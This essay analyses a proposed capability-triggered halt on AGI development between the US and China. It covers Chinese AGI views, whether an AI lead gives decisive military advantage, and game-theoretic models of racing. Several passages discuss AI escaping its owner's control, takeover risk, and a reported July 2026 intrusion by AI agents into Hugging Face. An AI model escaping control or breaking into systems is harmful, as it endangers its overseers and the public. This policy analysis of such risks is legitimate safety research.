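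If AGI can only be developed through robots, China's factories would matter more and a few months' lead in software would matter less. Chinese labs also have a motive to believe this, because they are short of advanced chips. Qian thinks the shortage, the government's emphasis on deployment and sincere scientific conviction have probably developed together. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, which recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI, likewise leaves open whether China prefers to lead through adoption or has had to adapt to American export controls. If it has mainly been adapting, a better supply of chips could change Chinese expectations as well as Chinese capabilities.

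China's leaders have encountered the idea of embodied AGI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. Qian reports that he thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to them. Still, she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials are interested in AGI but have not made it the centre of their strategy.

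Chinese developers are doing some of the work that American labs associate with an intelligence explosion. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement. These are the developers' own claims, but they suggest that a developer could approach a trigger for automated AI research without talking about AGI.

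### The CNAS study and the gap with American expectations

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the most direct attempt to weigh these signals, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*. The paper uses four "lenses" for interpreting events in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. Stokes concludes that China's approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

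That conclusion fits the documents better than either simpler account. The Jamestown Foundation is right that the state supports frontier research and can pursue adoption and AGI together. But support for AGI research does not show that leaders expect the winner of an AGI race to dominate, and the article cites no Chinese official who says so. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) is right to call the story of an escalating two-sided race misleading, but it appeared before the new Five-Year Plan, and Qian argues that such reassurance has become harder to sustain.

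The Chinese and American governments also differ less in what they expect from AI than the two countries' companies do. Trump and his advisers, like their Chinese counterparts, mostly talk about markets, wealth and military strength. Chinese leaders differ more from the Americans who expect an intelligence explosion, such as Aschenbrenner and some of Biden's officials. Few prominent people in China think as these Americans do, though Wu's views on the technology are close to theirs. Stokes doubts that building AGI would automatically give either country geopolitical dominance.

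### What open sources leave unknown

Outsiders see only what the Politburo chooses to publish about its meetings, so they cannot tell whether its members discussed a decisive advantage in private or what classified studies the PLA has given them. A government that expected to dominate through AGI would have good reason not to say so, since that would encourage its rivals to speed up their own AI development or cut off more chips.

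Some public statements are also meant for foreigners. CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, an English-language opinion piece from Tsinghua University's centre for international security, says that China treats AI as a global public good while others treat it as a strategic asset. It cites China's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. The offer may be sincere, but the Five-Year Plan's language about fierce competition suggests that Beijing treats AI as a strategic asset too.

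Observers can just as easily err in the other direction. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical of the whole country. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that the United States and its allies still cannot gather enough detail about Chinese AGI research to make rational decisions. It adds that agreements based on trust depend on open access to scientific literature. Inspectors might eventually learn which models China was training, but even with full access to its data centres they would not learn what Xi expected those models to do for him.

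### How Chinese expectations would affect a halt

If Chinese leaders do expect gradual gains from AI, they would give up less by halting than a government counting on the next model for victory. Factories, hospitals and ministries could keep adopting existing models, which is most of what "AI+" requires. Breaking the agreement would get China a better model, and perhaps sanctions or sabotage, but it would not end the rivalry.

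Officials in Beijing would also find this kind of agreement familiar. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, notes that the Five-Year Plan includes "trigger-based regulation", under which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks emerge. But she adds that the state often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible. That would be too late for a halt that only works if development stops a few weeks before it becomes dangerous.

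Chinese restraint would still depend on what China expects the United States to do. Suppose Chinese leaders value mutual restraint at 3, cheating a compliant United States at 2, mutual cheating at 1 and complying while the United States cheats at 0. They would comply if they thought American compliance at least 50 per cent likely. If they became convinced that a successful American breakout would subordinate China permanently, the value they place on complying while the United States cheats might fall to −50. They would then need to be about 98 per cent sure of American compliance, even though they would gain no more than before by cheating a compliant United States.

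They could reach that conclusion by reading American publications. Stokes advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. He presents these as precautions, but a Chinese planner could reasonably infer from them that American strategists would find being second intolerable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried in a December 2025 podcast about what would happen if China adopted the American belief late. In the passage Qian quotes, Ball reasoned that latecomers pay more to catch up and that "dangerous outcomes are very possible".

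The Chinese view of AGI also affects how drafters should write the trigger. A trigger that measures only training compute or the automation of programming could miss a system that improves through millions of interactions between robots and the physical world. The halt might then stop the American side's preferred route to AGI and leave China's open.

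## Testing whether capability at the trigger would give military advantage

American and Chinese leaders could both be wrong about what advanced AI would do for them. A model might pass the threshold in a halt agreement and still leave its owner unable to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Someone judging the agreement can ask four questions about the triggering capability:

1. Would its owner stay ahead long enough to use it before rivals had something similar?
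2. Could the owner's armed forces turn the model into working weapons and operations in that time?
3. Would rivals be unable to counter those weapons and operations?
4. Could the owner use them without suffering unacceptable nuclear retaliation?

A decisive strategic advantage requires a yes to all four, while a smaller first-mover advantage does not.

### The case for a decisive capability

Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to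 a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

Other writers have suggested different wonder weapons. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* mentions AI that could locate an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal or out-think human commanders. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists further powers that AGI's advocates have predicted, including defences that could stop a large nuclear strike and propaganda tools that could reprogram a rival's political system.

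Nobody has built any of these. The argument that one state could have them alone depends on a small lead in AI continuing to grow. Patell and Guest (2026) consider this possible in *Demonstrating Restraint*. An economic model from RAND describes a feedback loop outside the laboratory too, in which better technology leads to wider use, and experience from that use improves the technology. If such effects are strong, a short head start could turn into the century's worth of military progress that Aschenbrenner expects within a decade.

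Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report's prediction that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The comparison conveys how large a technological gap might become, but a nuclear-armed rival might be able to retaliate by destroying the stronger state's cities, which the Aztecs could not do to Spain.

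### How long a lead would last

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, put China's best models only months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, many of them Chinese, lagged by about four months.

Such estimates may understate the lead. Outsiders can compare only the models they can use, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released. When AI speeds up research, a lag of the same number of months also represents a larger gap in capability. A state that is behind would have to match the faster pace to keep that gap from growing.

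A halt would shrink the leader's lead before anyone defected, because slower states could catch up to the permitted level while the leader waited. If a state defected after the others had caught up, it would stay ahead only until they detected the violation and matched its progress, unless it used that time to automate its research.

The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if the United States develops superintelligence. He argues that unless the advantage were decisive immediately, an American monopoly might not last, just as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not subdue the Soviet Union in that time.

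Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. A lead of a few months might likewise matter a great deal during a war and much less in peacetime.

Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of only months would matter depended on rapid self-improvement. A researcher writing as Mateusz for the think tank Convergence Analysis points out that nobody knows what conditions that requires or what its limits are. He also argues that the longer the work takes, the more luck will affect who finishes first. A state therefore can't be confident of a lasting lead just because it is ahead when the trigger fires.

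### From a better model to a stronger army

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report on the United States and China proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow.

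New weapons would most directly affect whether a state could win a war. Economic growth could pay for weapons, and influence over information might weaken an opponent's government, but neither would disarm the opponent. Loss of control could leave the first state weaker than before. Stokes adds that AGI would have to perform specific, valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. He expects that a state would sometimes be unable to turn its AGI into power at all.

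In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon explains why the conversion takes time. Even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build factories, set up production and settle a thousand small policy questions. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the drones in combat. People and departments would disagree about many of these decisions, and some would withhold relevant information. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone could remove these obstacles, because they come from the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to change what they do.

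The state that leads in AI research could therefore be slower to field new weapons. Kahl and Mitre report that American security agencies lack early access to the latest models, buy technology slowly and resist changing their working culture. China requires its civilian and military sectors to share technology, which gives it an advantage in turning commercial products into military ones. The Chinese army could receive an equivalent model four months later and still be the first to use it.

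In the testimony that warned of wonder weapons, Mitre also told the senators that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more in military innovation than being first to a breakthrough. If AI generally follows that pattern, a sudden wonder weapon would be an exception.

Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that states would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely into their armed forces and economies. The rapid progress of 2026 makes his date for AGI less certain, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a defence ministry can retrain its officers or build a missile factory. If a state takes three years to field a weapon and its rivals catch up in one, it will probably never be the only state that has the weapon.

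### Hiding from a rival that sees more

AI might help an army most by finding targets. A force that could locate every enemy vehicle, aircraft and submarine could attack them all, and several nuclear analysts fear that satellites combined with AI will expose mobile missiles. The researcher Edward Geist disputes this in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasons in a review for the Arms Control Association, also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

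Some of the data will be false, perhaps because an enemy planted it or a sensor is faulty. Analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore, and they cannot get one from more data, because they would have to decide whether to trust that data too.

Computation is a separate problem, because many arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings and a planner needs an answer before the launchers move. If a satellite finds 40 objects and each might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations. Ten more objects multiply that number by about a thousand. When the evidence about one object also bears on the others, a computer can't simply classify them one at a time. More sensors would rule out some combinations, but Geist argues that the computing needed to use their data can grow faster than anyone can supply it.

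The defender would also deliberately make the attacker's task harder. Lin thinks it absurd to imagine a nuclear power standing by while its forces become easier to find. The defender knows its own weapons better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures in private. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, states put several warheads on each missile and added decoys. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped metal strips to confuse it and flew lower. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes with false radio and radar signals.

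Lin admires the book but identifies two ways around the computational argument. The mathematics applies to the worst case, and commanders may usually face easier ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it often takes much less computing.

These exceptions help a conventional army more than a state planning a nuclear first strike. Finding most of an enemy's tanks may be enough to win a battle, but a state that finds most of an enemy's missiles could still lose several cities to the rest. A nuclear defender would also try to create the worst case with decoys and unpredictable movements. Geist's argument gives good reason to doubt that better computers will make a disarming strike reliable, though it doesn't prove that no such strike could succeed.

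The first state to have AGI would have more to gain in conventional war. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the speed and accuracy of targeting, and that early users might seize or hold territory, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once several states had AGI, defence would benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. But he concedes that a defender would need time to adjust. A state that hoped to win a local war before then could be tempted to break a halt, even if it never expected to dominate the world.

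### Fearon on nuclear retaliation

Fearon argues that nuclear powers could still destroy each other's cities after AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. To escape this danger, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, and also hit mobile launchers, buried stores of warheads, and bombers that might be hidden or already in the air. Thousands of steps would have to go right, many of them involving missiles, sensors and people, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real opponent. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, so a leader would have no good way of knowing whether a forecast of success was accurate.

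The strike would have to be close to perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent has 300 warheads on separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300. In practice they would not be independent, because one software fault or misread sensor could spare every launcher of the same type.

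A nuclear state without AGI would also keep many ways to make the attack harder:

- It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy ships and submarines can't hunt them.
- It could isolate its command networks from the internet more thoroughly and encrypt messages with random codes printed on paper.
- It could use missiles that change course at random, or program them before launch so that they need no further instructions.
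- It could avoid missile defences altogether by releasing underwater drones near ports or smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country.

Fearon compares that last possibility to drug smuggling, which governments have failed to stop despite great efforts. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon acknowledges that states might take dangerous steps to restore their deterrents, and that the arms race would be costly.

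He also objects to arguments that assume a future AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He concedes that his conclusion would fail if an AI could control the minds of enemy officers. But he argues that a government that believed this would have little reason to race for such an AI, because nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with it. The sensible response would be to destroy all such research everywhere. He prefers to look for limits on what an AI could do. For example, if a general chose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence would lack the information to predict the result.

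### Why a richer state could not simply invade

Fearon's argument about territory follows from this vulnerability. Before nuclear weapons, the larger and more skilful side in a war between major powers could overpower the other. Nuclear powers compete instead by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, which a country can still do when it is losing on the battlefield. If it cares more about its own territory than the invader does, it will probably accept more risk, so it can deter an army far better than its own.

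North Korea is his example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to coerce North Korea into giving up its own. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of per cent a year plausible, but such growth would widen an economic gap that has not helped the United States in this case.

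The protection nuclear weapons give has limits. Fearon allows that a state with better weapons might take territory of marginal importance from a nuclear power, or much more from a state without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that nuclear powers can fight major wars over places such as Taiwan. A leader might see real gains in such places even with no prospect of ruling China or the United States.

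Mateusz argues that complete domination of China would require a far greater military advantage than the United States had in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where it was much stronger than its opponents but could not impose the governments it wanted.

### Pimpale's reply

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most direct case against this confidence in nuclear deterrence. He agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but he attributes this mainly to cost. An attacker must find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, hit hardened silos, and stop the enemy from launching when it detects the attack. It must also intercept surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks a state with a large lead in AI could afford to do all of this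 at once by the mid-2030s.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of countering a weapon relative to the cost of adding one. If a rival's missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker cannot afford to defend itself against retaliation. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the rival spends ten times as much to add a missile as the attacker spends to stop it.

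Pimpale then describes what the leader could build. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be kept in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of millions and so weaken the nuclear taboo. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, treats success against every other nuclear arsenal as a decisive strategic advantage.

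In the example of 300 warheads, if the attacker had interceptors that stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from 5 per cent to about 74 per cent. But a president would still face a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city, and no test could confirm that the risk was that low.

The tenfold fall in costs is harder to support. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 per cent. Some production costs might fall that far, because parts can be expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. Pimpale's example is star trackers, which measure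 a satellite's orientation and can cost over $100,000 although their components may cost only a few thousand. This makes large savings plausible but doesn't show that costs would fall tenfold.

Part of Fearon's objection would also remain if hardware became cheaper. An attacker could practise following submarines for months in peacetime, which would make its plan less speculative than he suggests, but it could not practise destroying them all at once along with every other launcher. Whether the defender can keep up also depends on more than missile prices, because decoys and smuggled bombs might cost much less than missiles.

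The attacker's preparations would also give a rival time to respond. The rival would see thousands of satellites going into orbit, and Pimpale accepts that it could build more weapons, disrupt the leader's chip supply or sabotage its AI training. He adds that such interference must come early, before the leader has trained highly capable systems. His argument is a serious warning about a long period of AI superiority, but it applies much less to a government that breaks a halt and expects to be ahead for a few months, unless that lead grows quickly enough to last for years.

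### Cyber attack as the exception

Cyber attack comes closest to passing the first two tests, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. An intelligence agency could start using a new model soon after training finished, so even a short lead might be useful. Leading models have also already shown the capability. In 2026 they carried out attacks on simulated networks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

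A successful attack on a simulated network leaves most military questions unanswered. The testers choose the computers and the flaws, and the simulation may have no staff to notice the intruder and shut systems down. The model usually attacks one network for a limited time. A disarming cyber attack would have to disable many unfamiliar military systems at once, including some not connected to the internet, and keep them disabled while the attacker's forces acted. A high score is good evidence that a model could help with espionage or sabotage, but it does not show that the model could take control of nuclear weapons or that its owner could predict how the other government would respond.

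Fearon expects the damage from an attack on nuclear communications to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. If malicious code damaged the weapons themselves, as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, repairs might take longer, but he expects that damage to be temporary too. Pimpale also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he worries that AI able to find new flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help an attacker confuse or delay it.

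The wonder weapon in Mitre's testimony would therefore not give a decisive advantage against a nuclear power. By his description, it would prevent the victim from retaliating with a cyber attack, but the victim's missiles might still work. A government under such an attack might also assume that a nuclear strike was imminent and launch its weapons before losing them.

Rivals could often counter a cyber advantage more cheaply than they could counter a new missile. They could repair a flaw once they discovered an intrusion, and they could use AI to search their own systems for other flaws. Fearon suggests that if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, each might lose confidence in its own weapons and become slightly less willing to start a war. If only one side could penetrate the other's systems and also find every intruder in its own, its conventional forces might gain a large advantage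 for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

For someone drafting a halt, cyber capability is the clearest case of a prize that is worth having without being decisive.

### What leaders believe about the advantage

Mueller argues that deterrence and stability depend more on what decision-makers believe than on how close AI actually is to AGI or what would follow from reaching it. A leader might attack a rival's data centres to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Mueller doesn't assume that Beijing would attack, since China's leaders might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use.

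A false belief could break a halt in the same way. With the payoffs used earlier, a state would cheat if it thought its bid for dominance had more than a 4 per cent chance of success. Suppose a leader thinks the triggering capability has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests, provided it has passed the earlier ones. The chance of passing all four is then about 13 per cent, so the leader would make the bid even while thinking it would probably fail.

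Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation gives such a leader a strong reason not to attack, but a weaker reason not to build the AI. A state can break the agreement, train the forbidden model and find out what it can do before deciding whether to attack anyone. If the model doesn't help against submarines, the state can decline to strike and keep whatever economic or cyber advantage it has gained.

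A rival would act on its own beliefs about military advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they think foreign governments might still go to war to stop the United States from getting one. They also think modest reassurance may be enough for a government that is unsure whether such an advantage exists, whether the Americans will get it, or whether they would use it to destroy other states.

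*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they trust their ability to retaliate. The same confidence could help a state keep to a halt while inspectors investigated a suspected violation.

Such testing would not necessarily change the mind of a rival that hoped to win. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so a cautious leader will doubt a forecast that it would succeed. But an ambitious leader can dismiss a forecast of failure for the same reason, and may break the halt to build a weapon that does not work.

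## Adding the shared risk of losing control to the calculation

A state that trains a forbidden model could lose control of it, and the model could then harm that state along with everyone else. Calculations of what a state gains by cheating have mostly left this danger out. If the AI that could bring victory also threatens the state that owns it, the gain from cheating may disappear just when critics expect it to be largest.

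### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gave an early mathematical account of the danger. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The greater the enmity between teams, the less a team values a rival's success, from 1 if it doesn't care who wins down to 0 if losing would be as bad as a disaster.

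A team can get ahead by cutting its precautions a little, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and capability can vary as widely as safety. By the paper's formulas, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

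More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If the two enemy teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspections would also show each state how close the other is, but under a halt they could show that a rival had stopped. The teams in the model can't stop, so they use the information only to decide how recklessly to race.

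In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, shared danger does little to restrain the teams, because one of them always builds the AI and bitter enemies have no reason to prefer defeat to disaster. The danger can stop a race only if the states can leave the AI unbuilt and would lose more from a catastrophe than they hope to gain from victory.

### An AI that could defeat its owner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, they argue, loss of control would be very harmful and fairly likely.

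Losing control of such an AI could do great harm because a system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner. Fast progress makes losing control more likely. A lead is most likely to be decisive if capabilities jump faster than rivals can follow, but such a jump would leave developers very little time to devise new controls. Methods that worked on weaker systems may also fail on much stronger ones, and racing states would be tempted to move resources from control research to capabilities.

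The argument weakens as the prize gets smaller. A government might cheat to get an AI that was very good at breaking into computers, even if it could not disarm a nuclear power. The AI's escape might be harmful but survivable, and the government might accept that risk.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

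That low figure depends on a mild penalty for trusting a cheat. The paper says elsewhere that a state concerned with survival would count being at a rival's mercy among the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the state needs to be 86 per cent confident. Inspections would then have to be much better than under the original numbers.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. In this case, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the AI and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. It considers losing control and being dominated equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the risk that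 the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to be so selfless.

By the same reasoning, the United States would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese breakout to below 10 per cent. The halt only has to make a rival's success less likely than a disaster at home, so it can work even if cheating remains possible.

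### The probability at which cheating stops paying

The August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* offers a simple way to calculate how dangerous AI must be before a state prefers restraint. It responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that deterrence could not work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Ash reasoned that a country can build a bomb without using it, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action, and the loser could not retaliate afterwards. He thought restraint would make sense only if the probability of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

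Suppose victory is worth W, catastrophe costs D, and q is the probability that the state which builds superintelligence loses control of it. If neither state builds, each gets 0. A state that breaks the agreement while its rival complies can expect

(1 − q)W − qD.

This is negative, and mutual restraint is therefore stable, when

q > W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good.

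Some leaders may see it that way. A commenter on the post pointed out that victory could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values. A ruler might also hope that superintelligence would greatly extend his life. If he expected to die within ten years, he might then accept a danger that most citizens would refuse.

How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the crossover. A state that breaks an agreement with a compliant rival gives up safety, and it wasn't in danger of losing the race. The harm from losing matters only if the rival might cheat, so it affects a state's fear of being cheated but not its gain from cheating. The post therefore treats verification and assurance as the hard part once the danger has passed the crossover.

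Its payoffs also show how much assurance a state would need. Assume that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that two racing states have equal chances. A state should then comply if its confidence in the rival is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). With D at nine times W:

- At the crossover itself, where q is 10 per cent, the state has to be certain that its rival will comply.
- If q is 20 per cent, it needs only 44 per cent confidence.
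- If q is 20 per cent but the state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, it needs 80 per cent.

Passing the crossover is therefore only a minimum requirement. A halt is much easier to keep when the danger is well above the crossover, and harder when each side thinks the other's victory would be intolerable.

### When a larger catastrophe doesn't help

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger does not deter states that are already racing. His model compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so.

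Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control. If it does, the leader gains 100 and the follower gains nothing. If it doesn't, each side loses 1,000. The leader also loses 10 by deploying, whatever the outcome. The leader's expected payoff is −130 (80 − 200 − 10), and the follower's is −200. A state that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore go first, even though it expects a loss. If each side would lose 10,000 from a loss of control instead, the leader's expected payoff is −1,930 and the follower's is −2,000. Going first is still better by 70, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it.

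Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The comparison leaves out the outcome a halt is meant to secure, in which neither state deploys and both get 0. A state that goes first ends up 130 worse off than that in the milder case and 1,930 worse off in the more severe one. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a larger catastrophe removes the gain from cheating but not the fear that the other state will cheat.

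Tan contrasts his result with theirs because the countries they describe choose before a race begins. A capability-triggered halt combines both situations, since states sign it in advance but keep competing until the trigger fires. Each would then face a rival that had been racing the day before, and that rival's habits of thought from the race would make Tan's conclusion more likely to hold.

However, the rival's decision to continue isn't fixed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. By the same logic, a visible stop by one side could change what the other expects. The order in which data centres shut down might therefore matter, as might having inspections already running when the halt is due.

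### Whether two projects are more dangerous than one

A state's fear of a cheating rival also depends on how much danger its own project would add. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer examined this for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then does the same. In his model, starting the process gives a state a benefit of 1 and causes both states an expected loss of r.

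*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) first assumes that the dangers add up, so that two projects cause twice the loss of one. If r is 0.75, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up at −0.5 instead of the 0 they could have had. If r is 1.5, each state loses 0.5 by starting, whatever the other does, so both would hold back without needing to trust each other.

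He then assumed that one project is as dangerous as two. With r still at 1.5, neither state would want to start alone. But once its rival has started, a state does better by joining in, because it gets the benefit and adds no danger. This is a stag hunt, and mutual racing becomes stable again.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two. At this level of risk, a state loses by joining in once its project adds more than two-thirds as much expected damage as its rival's did. A second project may add little if the main danger is a flaw common to all superintelligent AI, but every project adds some if the main danger is a series of accidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face. Evidence that separate projects increase the total danger would help a halt more than evidence that a single project is dangerous, because it would reduce the fear as well as the gain.

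Conitzer also compares the situation to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down. Neither tenant would light a candle if he lived alone, but if the other is already burning them, one more doesn't change whether the house burns down. He finds it hard to see why sensible tenants would both end up burning candles, unless they had always burned small, harmless ones and kept the habit when only large ones were sold.

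AI developers may be in the same position, having grown used to pushing ahead with weaker systems. A trigger agreed in advance could break the habit by marking the point at which the risk has become large. Conitzer notes that people can turn a gradual process into a sharp decision by clearly defining a red line. This is some reason to prefer a precise trigger even if its exact level is arbitrary.

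### The model of Roussel and colleagues

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the prize, the danger and the gap between rivals in one model. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Each state can win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival.

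The model has these main quantities:

- **W** is now the winner's advantage, from 0 (both sides benefit equally) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **s** is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and lower for one that races, so 1 − s is the risk from racing.
- **C** is the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- **σ** is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

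The paper describes four possible strategic worlds, depending on these values and the gap between the states. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could gain by racing. In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, they might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

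For equal rivals, a mutual pause is stable when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × 0.5 − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

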